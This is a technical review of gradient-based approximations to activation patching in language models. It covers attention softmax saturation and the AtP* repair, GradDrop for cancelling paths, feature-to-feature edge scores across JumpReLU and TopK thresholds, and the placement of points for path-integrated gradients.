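Kramár and colleagues looked for saturation in four Pythia models from 2023, which have between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They used three single prompt pairs. In the first, the clean prompt names Barcelona and the model has to fill in the country, while the reference prompt names Beijing. In the second, the clean prompt says that Michael and Jessica went to the bar and Michael gave a drink to someone, so the answer is Jessica. In the reference prompt, Ashley gives the drink to Michael. The third is the pair of unrelated sentences mentioned earlier. They also built two larger sets, one of 120 name-completion pairs and one of 100 pairs in which the next word is "a" or "an".

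They patched the query, key, value and output vectors of each attention head, and each MLP neuron, separately at each token position. The metric was the model's loss on the correct next token of the clean prompt, so all the results concern effects on the output.

For the Barcelona pair in Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues compared how attention components ranked by exact effect and by attribution patching. Many components with large effects ranked low by attribution patching, and most of these false negatives were queries and keys. For many of these, patching the query or key caused a large change in at least one attention weight.

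That pattern fits saturation but does not prove it. A patch that moves a lot of attention also changes the head's output a lot, and later layers may respond nonlinearly to a large change. Computing the softmax exactly while keeping the linear approximation for everything after it can separate the two explanations. When Kramár and colleagues did this, the number of false negatives among attention components fell sharply. If the errors had come mainly from later layers, this change would not have removed them.

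The plot compares ranks for one pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues did not test how close the estimated effect sizes were to the true ones, and they did not study false positives, because they assumed that a researcher would measure the highest-ranked components' effects with exact patching anyway.

### Recomputing the attention weights

Ordinary attribution patching linearly approximates everything between the query and the output. The fix is to compute the attention softmax exactly and start the linear approximation at the attention weights.

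For queries, one runs the model on the reference prompt and stores every head's queries, then runs it on the clean prompt and stores the keys and attention weights. Combining the reference queries with the clean keys and applying the softmax gives the weights $A^{\text{patch}}$ that each query would produce if one patched it alone. A single calculation per head covers all token positions, since each query affects only the weights at its own position. An ordinary backward pass through the clean run gives the gradients $g_k$, and the estimate for a query is

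$$\hat I_{\text{query}} = \sum_k \big(A_k^{\text{patch}} - A_k\big)\, g_k .$$

In the three-token example above, this gives 1.99, the exact answer.

Keys are harder because a key at position $j$ affects the attention weights at every query position from $j$ onwards. If $A_{tk}$ is the weight that position $t$ puts on position $k$, the estimate sums over all of them:

$$\hat I_{\text{key } j} = \sum_{t \ge j} \sum_k \big(A_{tk}^{\text{patch } j} - A_{tk}\big)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{tk}} .$$

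A naive implementation recomputes a softmax over up to $T$ source positions for every pair of query and key positions, so its compute grows as $T^3$, where $T$ is the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to $T^2$ by using the fact that patching one key changes only one score at each query position.

Fix a query position and drop the index $t$. If patching key $j$ changes its score by $\Delta_j$, the new weight is

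$$A'_j = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{A_j}{1 - A_j} + \Delta_j\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. All the other weights shrink or grow by a common factor, because their scores have not changed relative to each other. The inner sum therefore simplifies to

$$\frac{A'_j - A_j}{1 - A_j}\,\big(g_j - \bar g\big), \qquad \bar g = \sum_k A_k g_k .$$

The average $\bar g$ is the same for every key, so computing it once per query position is enough. Each key then needs only a few multiplications.

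In the same notation, ordinary attribution patching gives $A_j \Delta_j (g_j - \bar g)$, so the repair changes only the factor multiplying $(g_j - \bar g)$. For small $\Delta_j$ the two factors are approximately equal, since $A'_j - A_j \approx A_j(1 - A_j)\Delta_j$. They diverge when the score moves far enough to leave the flat part of the softmax.

When $A_j$ is very close to 1, floating-point arithmetic may round the formula's $1 - A_j$ to zero. These are exactly the saturated cases the repair is meant to handle. Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by working with logarithms and computing the log-odds of the highest-scoring position directly from the scores.

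The fix for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. It needs no extra backward pass, because the one that attribution patching already runs also computes the gradients with respect to the attention weights.

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, and patching a query or key doesn't change those vectors, so the repair computes the change in the head's output exactly. The estimate still approximates the effect of this change on later layers as linear, using the gradient at the head's original output. If one head's output determines where a later head attends, and the later head's softmax is saturated, the estimate will still miss that effect.

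When Kramár and colleagues reversed the usual direction of the swap and put clean values into the reference run on the set of 120 name-completion pairs, their improved method ranked components notably worse, and they say they have no satisfactory explanation. The repair recomputes the patched head's softmax in either direction, so saturation in that head cannot be the reason. The cause must lie in the part of the estimate that is still linear, or in how the method combines estimates.

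### Effects that cancel

Attribution patching also missed some components because their effects along different paths nearly cancel, not because of saturation. Suppose a neuron has the same two effects as the plural-noun feature earlier, 2 directly and −1.8 through a later layer. If the gradient overstates the second by 11%, the estimated total is about zero instead of 0.2, and the neuron falls to the bottom of the ranking even though the estimate for each path was quite good.

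Recomputing a softmax may make one of those estimates more accurate, but a small remaining error can still be large compared with the total. When a softmax is saturated, by contrast, the estimate for a single path is badly wrong, and correcting the step where the slope is close to zero is enough to fix it.

Kramár and colleagues' remedy for cancellation is GradDrop. It runs one backward pass for each of the model's $L$ layers. In pass $\ell$, it sets the gradient through layer $\ell$'s contribution to the residual stream to zero, which removes every path that goes through that layer. If $\hat I_\ell$ is the resulting estimate for a component on one prompt pair, the component's score is

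$$\frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat I_\ell\big| .$$

The divisor is $L - 1$ because the pass that drops the component's own layer gives zero for that component. Reusing intermediate results cuts the extra work to about $(L+1)/2$ backward passes.

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the negative path goes through layer 7. Dropping layer 7 leaves an estimate of 2. Each of the other passes gives zero, either because the two paths still cancel or because the pass removes the neuron's own layer. The score is 2/11, or 0.18. This is close to the true effect of 0.2 only by coincidence, since with 36 layers the score would be 0.06. GradDrop moves the neuron up from the bottom of the ranking, so a researcher is more likely to patch it exactly, but the score is a poor measure of the effect's size and has no sign.

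On the Barcelona pair in Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives among neurons. To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect on the output by its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that other paths cancel most of the direct effect. For the three largest false negatives that GradDrop corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 among components that had any direct effect. The first two ratios are consistent with cancellation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation could explain its error only if two indirect paths cancelled each other.

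For attention components on the same prompts, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop also helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, because whether two paths cancel tends to depend on the prompts. For sets of prompts, they therefore recommend recomputing the softmax without GradDrop for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons. For single prompt pairs, they recommend using GradDrop and the recomputed softmax together, a method they call AtP\*.

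Even with both remedies, AtP\* may miss a large effect. To bound how large, Kramár and colleagues patch many random subsets of components, each of which includes any given component with small probability. They estimate a component's effect as the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that do not. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the largest effect outside the top 1,024 components. The estimate is unbiased only if effects are additive. If pairs of components interact, the bias is the inclusion probability times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. Self-repair is an interaction of this kind, so the bound is less reliable for components that act through attention.

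### Applying the repair to a dictionary feature

A query vector belongs to one head at one token position, but every later head can read a feature from the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, a feature in the stream after the sixth layer feeds the queries, keys and values of 72 heads. Kramár and colleagues suggest using their method on sparse autoencoder features, but they tested it only on neurons and the vectors of attention heads.

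The first change the repair needs is a way to turn the feature's change into changes in each head's scores. Suppose the feature at token position $p$ changes by $\Delta f$ and has direction $v$. If we hold the scale $\rho$ of the layer normalization fixed, the head's query and key at position $p$ change by

$$\Delta q = \frac{\Delta f}{\rho}\, W_Q v, \qquad \Delta k = \frac{\Delta f}{\rho}\, W_K v,$$

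where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that compute the head's queries and keys. The change in the query alters all the scores at position $p$. The change in the key alters one score at each later position. At position $p$ itself, the score for attending to the same token depends on both changes, and their product $\Delta q \cdot \Delta k$ is a further term that a gradient leaves out.

One then recomputes the softmax at position $p$ in full and uses the formula that takes less compute for keys at each later position. The feature also changes the head's value vector at $p$, so weights and values can change together. The exact change in the head's output is the new weights times the new values, minus the old weights times the old values. Multiplying only the change in weights by $g$ and adding the usual gradient estimate for the values would leave out the product of the two changes.

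Kramár and colleagues work out the closest existing case in an appendix. They consider an edge from an earlier component to a single head's query or key, where the earlier component adds a known vector to the stream, as a feature does. An ordinary gradient estimate for such an edge takes one dot product. Recomputing the softmax multiplies that part of the cost by

$$\min\left(\frac{T+1}{2},\; d_k\Big(1 + \frac{T+1}{2d}\Big)\right),$$

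where $T$ is the number of tokens, $d$ the dimension of the stream and $d_k$ the dimension of the keys. For GPT-2 Small, with $d = 768$ and $d_k = 64$, the factor is about 50 for a prompt of 100 tokens and 107 for a prompt of 1,024. The overhead is therefore much larger than for single queries and keys, where the repair takes less than two forward passes in total.

Sparsity offsets some of this computation, because features that are off in both runs need no estimate. Kramár and colleagues cite dictionaries for a 500-neuron layer with only 10 to 20 features active per token, which gives 20 to 50 times fewer components to test than neurons. At that level of sparsity, exactly patching every active feature is practical in larger models than exactly patching every neuron.

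Summing the repaired estimates over all heads covers the paths on which the feature reaches a head directly. It doesn't cover a path on which the feature changes the output of a head in layer 7, which in turn changes where a head in layer 9 attends. The estimate still treats the layer 9 softmax as linear on that path. Recomputing every later softmax in order, with updated inputs, would take nearly as much computation as patching the feature and rerunning the model.

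When the metric is the value of a later feature, $g$ is that feature's gradient with respect to the attention weights. Estimating the effect is easier if the two features are one layer apart, because only one attention softmax lies between them. Once that softmax is recomputed, the remaining error comes from the normalization, the MLP and the later feature's selection rule.

Cancellation affects only estimates of the total effect between features, since the direct effect follows a single path. Estimating total effects with GradDrop takes an extra backward pass for each layer between the two features, repeated for every later feature. Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of their recommended procedure for edges between components, since a researcher who scores each edge separately can see the paths that cancel.

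### How often saturation matters

Researchers on an online forum disagreed about whether saturation is a practical problem for gradient attributions. One reported that gradient estimates, especially those averaged along a path, nearly matched the effects of removing each component in turn. Another objected that a head with a saturated softmax is probably doing something the network has learned to do reliably, so a method that scores it zero ignores some of the most important structure. The objector did not know how often this happens in current language models. The developers whose method prompted the discussion had seen little difference between gradients and removal, but mostly in a small hand-coded network, and they expected plain gradients to fail at larger scale.

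The two positions are compatible, because estimates can agree with exact effects for nearly all components and still miss a few large ones. Kramár and colleagues found something like this even after their repairs. Finding only 90% of the most important components, instead of all of them, took much less compute, so the components that AtP\* still ranked too low were a small minority. A correlation over all components would hardly show such errors, but one of them could badly mislead a researcher looking for the head that matters most.

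*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) summarizes the case for GIM, Edin and colleagues' modified gradient method, as a claim that an easily saturated softmax gradient is a major reason why gradient attribution fails in language models. Edin and colleagues themselves counted cases related to self-repair. They took the 1% of attention weights with the largest product of weight and gradient, and looked for cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of $g$. They found such cases in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. They chose the thresholds only to get a countable set of examples. The count shows that near-zero score gradients are common at positions the model relies on. It doesn't show that attribution patching is wrong about single patches there, because the exact effect of changing one of those scores is also small.

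Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the whole downstream network responds, and that earlier fixes such as AtP\* correct only a local step. Their most direct evidence comes from MLP neurons patched before the activation function. Across three models, the full network's curvature along the patch was 2 to 66 times larger than the activation function's alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is a strong reason not to predict a neuron's error from its activation function, but it is only weak evidence about a softmax.

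They also compared AtP\* with plain attribution patching on the attention heads of Pythia-410M, and AtP\* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%. However, they patched the heads' outputs, which come after the softmax, so recomputing that softmax could not have helped. They also wrote their own version of AtP\* because no official code was available. In their description, the query and key repair makes the softmax linear in the backward pass, and GradDrop suppresses gradients from components whose activation region changes. In the original by Kramár and colleagues, the repair recomputes the softmax exactly, and GradDrop removes one layer at a time. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the original repair helps for queries and keys.

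How much of an effect runs through the attention weights also depends on what one patches. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched whole residual-stream states and held the attention weights at their original values, 90% of the effect on the output remained, so saturation could have hidden only a small part of it. The trained directions described earlier relied far more on the attention weights, and a dictionary feature that mainly affects where later heads attend may do so too. One can check a single feature without patching it by computing how far it moves each head's scores and comparing that with $\log(1/\alpha)$ for the tokens that currently get almost no weight from that head.

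## Gradients between two features: thresholds and activation functions

Estimates of one feature's effect on a later feature must also account for the later feature's encoder. Most features are off on any given token, and slightly changing an off feature's score leaves its value at zero. The gradient of that value is therefore zero, even when the patch would switch the feature on.

### The edge formula

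Marks and colleagues score the edge from a feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ by the effect that $u$ has on the output metric $m$ through $d$. To measure this exactly, one would give $u$ its replacement value, hold everything between the two features at its original value, and record the value that $d$ takes. One would then run the original prompt with only $d$ changed, set to the recorded value, and see how far $m$ moves. Their estimate replaces both steps with gradients:

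$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\right|_{d_0} \left.\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\right|_{u_0} (u_1 - u_0).$$

Subscript 0 marks original values and subscript 1 marks the replacement value. The formula linearizes at two points, the original values $u_0$ and $d_0$. Multiplying the gradient of $d$ at $u_0$ by the change in $u$ estimates the change in $d$, and multiplying that estimate by the gradient of the metric at $d_0$ estimates the change in the metric.

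Each gradient can be wrong on its own. Let $F(d)$ be the metric as a function of $d$, $\Delta d$ the true change in $d$, and $\widehat{\Delta d}$ the estimated change. The error of the edge score is

$$F'(d_0)\big(\widehat{\Delta d} - \Delta d\big) + \Big[F'(d_0)\,\Delta d - \big(F(d_0 + \Delta d) - F(d_0)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose a patch switches $d$ on, from 0 to 2, and this raises the metric by 1. The slope of the metric is also 1 at $d = 0$, but it decreases as $d$ increases. Because $d$ is off at its original value, $\widehat{\Delta d}$ is zero and the edge scores 0. If we correct only the estimate of $\Delta d$, the edge scores 2, which is as far from the true effect of 1 as the original score was. The correction is still worth making, because an edge that scores 0 is left out of the circuit.

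For single nodes, Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points on the path between the node's two values. They did not do this for edges, which would need two averages, one of $\partial d/\partial u$ along the path of $u$ and one of $\partial m/\partial d$ along the path of $d$.

The later node can also be a dictionary's error term, which is a vector. Computing its full Jacobian would take one backward pass per entry. Marks and colleagues avoid this by computing the metric's gradient with respect to the error term, holding that gradient constant, and taking its dot product with the error term. This dot product is a single number, so one more backward pass gives the product of the metric's gradient and the Jacobian for every earlier node.

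### Leaving out paths through other nodes

Some pairs of nodes have nothing between them, such as a feature of the residual stream and a feature of the MLP output in the same layer of Pythia. For these, an ordinary backward pass gives $\partial d/\partial u$ directly. Between the residual streams of two neighbouring layers, however, lie the outputs of an attention layer and an MLP, and $u$ can affect $d$ through either. Marks and colleagues score those paths as edges of their own, so in the 2024 version of their method they subtract them:

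$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial u} - \sum_{c} \frac{\partial d}{\partial c}\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial u},$$

where $c$ runs over the features and error terms in between.

The sum has to include the error terms. Suppose $u$ pushes the MLP's output in a direction that would, after a larger push, switch on an inactive feature. For a tiny push that feature stays at zero, so the error term changes instead. The total for the path is right, but it is attributed to the error term rather than the feature.

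The subtraction works in Pythia because attention and MLP read the residual stream in parallel, so neither affects the other within a layer. In a model whose MLP reads the attention layer's output, some paths run through both. Suppose the direct path contributes 2, the path through attention alone −0.5, the path through the MLP alone −1, and the path through both −0.3, for a total of 0.2. If one computes every factor by ordinary backpropagation, the product for attention is −0.8 and the product for the MLP is −1.3. Subtracting both from the total gives 2.3 for the direct path instead of 2, because each product includes the path through both.

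In their 2025 version, which adds the open model Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues instead block the gradient at every node in between, so the backward pass gives the direct derivative without any subtraction. Both versions take the gradient at the original values.

### How an encoder switches features on and off

*Jumping Ahead* (2024), the paper on JumpReLU dictionaries, gives the encoder the general form $f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$. The expression in brackets computes a score $s$ for each feature, and $\sigma$ keeps some scores and sets the rest to zero. ReLU keeps the positive scores, JumpReLU keeps those above a positive threshold $\theta$ learned for each feature, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest at each token.

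The slope of a feature's value with respect to its own score is 1 when the feature is on and 0 when it is off, whichever activation function the dictionary uses. When the feature switches on, its value rises continuously from 0 under ReLU, jumps from 0 to the threshold $\theta$ under JumpReLU, and jumps from 0 to the score of the displaced feature under TopK.

When a feature is off, the gradient of its value with respect to everything earlier in the model is zero, so most derivatives between features are zero. For Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues used JumpReLU dictionaries with 16,384 features, choosing dictionaries with close to 100 features active per token. More than 99% of the features are therefore off at a typical token.

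As a result, a feature can appear in a circuit with a large effect but no apparent causes. Suppose the original prompt is "The teacher", the replacement is "The teachers", and a plural-noun feature is off in the original run and on in the replacement run. Its node score is $\partial m/\partial d$ times its change in value. The derivative $\partial m/\partial d$ is the metric's gradient projected onto the feature's direction, and it does not depend on whether the feature is on. The feature can therefore score highly as a node and enter the circuit, while every edge leading into it scores exactly zero.

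### Gradients across a threshold

If the later feature's score changes in proportion to the earlier feature, a gradient estimates the change in score exactly, so any remaining error comes from the encoder.

When a ReLU feature's score goes from −0.5 to 2, its value goes from 0 to 2. A gradient estimate of this change multiplies a slope by the change in score, 2.5. The slope at the original score is 0, so the estimate is 0. The slope at the replacement score is 1, so the estimate is 2.5. The feature is on for 80% of the path between the two scores, so the average slope is 0.8, which gives the exact answer, 2.

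Now take a JumpReLU feature with threshold 1 whose score goes from 0.5 to 3, so that its value goes from 0 to 3. The true change is 3, but the slope at the original value again gives an estimate of 0, and the slope at the replacement value gives 2.5. The feature is again on for 80% of the path, so the path average gives 2.

The table also shows both patches in reverse, where the later feature switches off.

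| Estimate of the change in the later feature | ReLU, score −0.5 to 2 | ReLU, score 2 to −0.5 | JumpReLU, score 0.5 to 3 | JumpReLU, score 3 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact change | 2 | −2 | 3 | −3 |
| Gradient at the original value | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Gradient at the replacement value | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Gradient averaged along the path | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

The gradient at the original value misses the whole effect when a patch switches a feature on, but when a patch switches a feature off, it is wrong only by the size of the final score, which is 0.5 in both examples. For JumpReLU, when the feature is switched off, this gradient is more accurate than the path average, which is wrong by 1. A researcher who has two prompts and can compute only one gradient per target should therefore patch into the run where the later feature is on.

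TopK adds an error that can occur even when a feature's own score doesn't change. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.8, so the third is off. If a patch raises the third score to 3.3, the third feature turns on with a value of 3.3 and the second feature's value drops from 3 to 0. The path average for the third feature counts only the rise from 3 to 3.3, so it estimates a change of 0.3, which is 11 times too small. The second feature's score stayed the same, so every gradient estimate of its change is 0, but the true change is −3.

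### Whether path averages cope with a jump

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) raised this problem for a closely related encoder in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. A gated encoder uses one calculation to determine whether a feature is on and another to determine how strong it is, so the feature's value can jump when it turns on or off. They warned that this jump causes trouble for methods that approximate a path integral with a few gradients, such as that of Marks and colleagues.

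In the online discussion of the paper, Sam Marks objected that path averages handle a discontinuity well as long as some sampled points lie close to it on both sides. Neel Nanda, a co-author, replied that the method uses only derivatives, which are the same for a ReLU and a JumpReLU, and Marks agreed.

The JumpReLU example supports Nanda's point. Ten evenly spaced points between 0.5 and 3 give an estimate of 2. A thousand points, with hundreds close to the threshold, give the same estimate because the slope is 0 just below the threshold and 1 just above it. The estimate of 2 is the exact change of a different function, $\max(s - 1, 0)$, which has the same slope as the JumpReLU everywhere except at the threshold. Whenever a patch switches a JumpReLU feature on or off, the path average underestimates the size of the change by $\theta$, however many points one samples. The error matters more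 when the threshold is large relative to the feature's usual values. With a threshold of 1, the estimate misses 5% of the effect when a feature switches on with a value of 20, and two thirds when it switches on with a value of 1.5.

Marks's condition would be right for a steep ramp, because a ramp, unlike a jump, has a slope that dense sampling can pick up. For example, if the value rose in a straight line from 0 at a score of 0.95 to 1.05 at a score of 1.05, and equalled the score after that, the slope on the ramp would be 10.5. Ten points, spaced 0.25 apart and starting from the replacement end, would put one point on the ramp and give an estimate of 4.6. A thousand points would give 3.0, the correct answer.

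Marks also guessed that a single gradient at the original value would do about as badly with a ReLU as with a jump. This is correct for a feature that switches on, since the estimate is 0 in both cases.

The objection applies more to effects on a later feature than to effects on the output. Marks and colleagues compute the gradient of the output as if the dictionaries along the way were not there. Each dictionary and its error term together reproduce the activation exactly, so this gives the true gradient of the original model, and no threshold lies on the path. Thresholds matter when the gradient starts from a feature's value, as it does for an edge.

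Training a gated dictionary has the same problem. Rohin Shah, another co-author, explained in the discussion that the on-off step blocks all gradients from the reconstruction error, so without an extra term the sparsity penalty would train the encoder to keep every feature off. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added a term that trains the on-off decision through an ordinary ReLU.

### A later feature as the metric

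An edge score measures an effect on the output, whereas Mueller measured effects on the feature that responds to the next item in a sequence. This target was feature 14,579 in the dictionary for the fourth attention layer of Pythia-70M (layer 3, counting from 0), and the metric was

$$y = -f_{14579}.$$

The minus sign makes the scores easier to read, because a feature gets a positive score if removing it lowers the target and so raises $y$. There was no second prompt, so Mueller replaced the value of every earlier feature with zero. He kept features that scored above 0.4 and edges that scored above 0.04. The search covered nearly 600,000 features, too many to patch one at a time, so he estimated the scores with gradients, using the same path average for nodes as Marks and colleagues.

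Besides the chain of number detectors, the circuit contained a chain of punctuation features. Features in the earliest layer responded to all commas, features in the next layer only to commas inside lists of numbers, and features in the layer after that to both the commas and the items in those lists. The circuit also contained features for numbers inside citations. Mueller suspected that these reflected the texts used for the search rather than how the model continues a sequence in general. Effects on features are easier to find than effects on the output, and Mueller warned that a graph with every such effect would quickly become too large to interpret.

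The target's encoder uses a ReLU, so the path average can handle its threshold. Suppose the target has a value of 2, and removing an earlier feature lowers its pre-ReLU score by 5, to −3. The exact change in the target's value is −2, but the gradient at the original value gives an estimate of −5. Averaging over ten points gives −1.5, because Mueller's scheme samples the replacement end of the path but not the original end. More points bring the estimate close to −2. Edges between the earlier features still use single gradients at the original values. On tokens where the target is off, its gradient is zero, so every earlier feature gets an estimated effect of zero.

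Removing an active feature can fail to reveal a cause when another feature would have produced the same effect. Mueller therefore recommends also injecting high values into inactive features to see whether they can produce it. In many such tests, the target starts inactive and the researcher wants to know whether the injection activates it. The gradient at the original value is zero in these cases. Averaging the gradient along the path to the injected value would find the effect on a ReLU target, but only the part above the threshold on a JumpReLU target.

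### Estimating the score before applying the rule

The threshold is a known function of one number, so there is no need to approximate it. One can use the gradient to estimate how far the later feature's score moves, add this to the original score, and then apply the encoder's rule exactly:

$$\widehat{\Delta d} = \sigma\big(s_d + \widehat{\Delta s_d}\big) - \sigma(s_d).$$

This gives the exact change in all four columns of the table, because the gradient estimates the change in score perfectly there. It is the same idea as recomputing an attention softmax and using gradients only for the rest.

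For the direct effect between the residual streams of two layers, no gradient is needed at all. The stream carries $u$'s direction $v_u$ forward unchanged, and the later dictionary's encoder multiplies it by the row $e_d$ that computes $d$'s score. The change in score is exactly

$$\Delta s_d = (e_d \cdot v_u)\,(u_1 - u_0).$$

One matrix multiplication gives this for every feature in the later dictionary. TopK requires all of these results because a TopK feature's value depends on all the other scores. Only the total effect, which includes the responses of attention and the MLP, needs to be estimated.

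Li's Jacobian entry is the derivative of the later feature's score before the rule is applied, so it can be nonzero even when that feature is off. But using the derivative of the score without then applying the rule causes the opposite mistake of counting effects that don't occur. If a patch raises a score from −5 to −2, the feature stays off and nothing later in the model changes, but the estimated effect is an increase of 3. With tens of thousands of off features at each token, such false effects would far outnumber the real ones. Farnik and colleagues avoid them by differentiating after the rule, but this also excludes the few features that the patch would switch on.

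Applying the rule afterwards does not remove every error, because the estimated score can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the score rises from 0.5 to 1.05, but the estimated score is 0.95. The error in the score is only 0.1, but the estimated change in the feature is 0 and the true change is 1.05. A ReLU feature has no jump, so a small error in its score causes at most a small error in its value.

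### What researchers have checked against exact patching

Marks and colleagues compared gradient estimates with exact patches for individual features and error terms in Pythia-70M, using 30 prompts in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. Attribution patching was mostly accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where their path average was noticeably better. The comparison covered only effects on the output, computed with gradients that bypass the encoders, so it does not test the edge scores or the thresholds.

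Their test of circuit faithfulness does not check the edges either. It depends only on which nodes are in the circuit, so a circuit with the right nodes would get the same result even if its connections were wrong.

To check the estimate directly, one could patch $u$, let the model recompute up to $d$, and compare the change in $d$ with the estimate. Between neighbouring layers this takes little compute, because only one layer has to run again and a single run gives the exact change in every feature of the later dictionary. The public TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M keep 16 features per token, so 16 runs would measure the effects of every active feature at one token position. The runs would also show how often a patch switches a later feature on, the case where the gradient at the original value fails completely.

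## Averaging gradients along a path

When the slope of the metric changes between the original value and the replacement value, a gradient at one point gives a poor estimate of the effect. Averaging gradients over many points between the two values accounts for these changes. The idea comes from integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to measure how much each input of a neural network, such as each pixel of an image, contributes to the output.

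Integrated gradients compares an input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, for example a black image. All the inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline to $x$. If $F$ is the network's output, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give the score of input $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

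The scores of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$ as $\alpha$ rises. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives both the total change in output and the sum of the scores, so the two are equal.

### One activation moving alone

The same average works for an activation inside a language model. As before, let $g(t) = F(a_0 + t(a_1 - a_0))$ be the metric when one component is a fraction $t$ of the way from its original value $a_0$ to its replacement value $a_1$. Then

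$$\begin{aligned} F(a_1) - F(a_0) &= g(1) - g(0) = \int_0^1 g'(t)\, dt \\ &= (a_1 - a_0)\cdot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(a_0 + t(a_1 - a_0)\big)\, dt . \end{aligned}$$

The left side is the exact patching effect, and the last expression is the path-integrated gradient. No other component moves independently, so the whole change is due to this one. The proof requires that $g$ has no jumps. It allows kinks such as the one in a ReLU, but the first line fails at a JumpReLU threshold.

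In practice, one averages a finite number of gradients. In the saturated attention example, a patch moved a score from 6 to −6 and the attention weight fell by 0.995. The gradient at either end predicted a change of −0.030, and the gradient at the midpoint predicted −3.0. Averaging the gradients at ten evenly spaced points, starting from the replacement end, gives −0.994. Most of the ten gradients are close to zero, and nearly all of the total comes from the few points near a score of 0.

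The estimate is −0.984 with five points, −0.850 with three and −1.515 with two. Its accuracy depends on the distance between neighbouring points relative to the width of the steep part of the curve. If the score went from 30 to −30, ten points would lie 6 apart, and the estimate would be −1.53 because one point falls on the steepest spot. If it went from 33 to −27, the same ten-point rule would give −0.54. The exact effect is −1.00 in both cases. Ten steps are therefore enough only if the patch does not move the score too far.

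### Where to put the points

Marks and colleagues use ten points and print the estimate as

$$\Big(\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \big|_{\alpha a_0 + (1-\alpha) a_1}\Big)(a_1 - a_0), \qquad \alpha \in \{0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9\}.$$

The printed formula omits the factor of 1/10 that turns the sum into an average, which would make every score about ten times too large. The scores reportedly agree closely with exact effects, so the computation presumably includes the factor.

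The ten points include the replacement end ($\alpha = 0$) and leave out the original end ($\alpha = 1$). With $N$ points of this kind, the leading error is

$$\frac{1}{2N}\big(g'(1) - g'(0)\big),$$

which is half the difference between the slopes at the two ends, divided by the number of points. In the example from 6 to −6 the slopes at the ends are equal, so this error disappears. It is large when only one end is saturated, as when the score goes from 6 to 0.

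Two other placements remove it. The trapezoid rule includes each end at half weight, and the midpoint rule puts each point in the middle of its interval. Their errors shrink as $1/N^2$ instead of $1/N$. The table compares the placements on the move from 6 to 0, where the exact effect is −0.498.

| Number of intervals | Replacement end included | Original end included | Both ends, half weight | Midpoints of intervals |
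|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.500 | −0.015 | −0.757 | −0.271 |
| 5 | −0.646 | −0.349 | −0.497 | −0.498 |
| 10 | −0.572 | −0.423 | −0.497 | −0.498 |

Averaging the gradient over ten points that include only one end of the path still gives an error of 15%, while averaging over five midpoints is almost exact. The midpoint rule takes no more compute than the rule Marks and colleagues use. The trapezoid rule needs one more gradient, at the original value, but an ordinary backward pass computes that gradient for all components at once.

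Sotoudeh and Thakur measured errors of this kind in image classifiers in 2019. Their networks used ReLU and similar functions, so along any straight line between two images the output is made of straight pieces, each with a constant gradient. They found where the pieces end, multiplied each piece's gradient by its length and added the results to get the exact integral.

They then tested the usual practice of adding points until the scores summed to roughly $F(x) - F(x')$. On three networks trained on small photographs, the scores differed from the exact ones by 24%, 25% and 45% on average. A correct sum is therefore weak evidence that the individual scores are correct, because errors in the scores of different inputs can cancel.

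To get within 5% of the exact scores, a rule that included only one end of the path needed 137 to 278 points on average, depending on the network, and the trapezoid rule needed 92 to 223. These averages are far below the number of straight pieces, which ranged from about 2,600 to 14,000, but they leave out images that needed more than 1,000 points. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found cases where five points happened to give an accurate score but four or six did not. In every network, the trapezoid rule did worse than the one-ended rules on some images.

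The exact method does not carry over to language models, because softmax and GELU are not piecewise linear. The point counts do not carry over either, because the image experiments moved every pixel from black to its full value, and patching one feature is a much smaller change. For a single activation, one patched run is a simpler check, since it gives the exact effect.

### What moves along the path

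For a single activation, averaging ten gradients takes ten forward and ten backward passes, while exact patching takes one forward pass. Averaging saves compute only if many components share the same passes, and then the path changes all of them at once.

Marks and colleagues state that they can process any number of nodes in parallel as long as none depends on another. They add that the extra compute grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model. It does not grow with the number of features, which is possible only if the computation moves all the features in a layer's dictionary in the same run, even though the formula describes one feature.

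Marks and colleagues trained 19 dictionaries for Pythia-70M, one for the token embeddings and three for each of the six layers. Across all 19, an average of 1,864 features are active per token. Setting each feature to zero in turn takes 1,864 forward passes for one token. Averaging ten gradients separately for each feature would take 18,640 forward and backward passes. Moving one dictionary at a time takes at most 190 forward and backward passes for the whole prompt.

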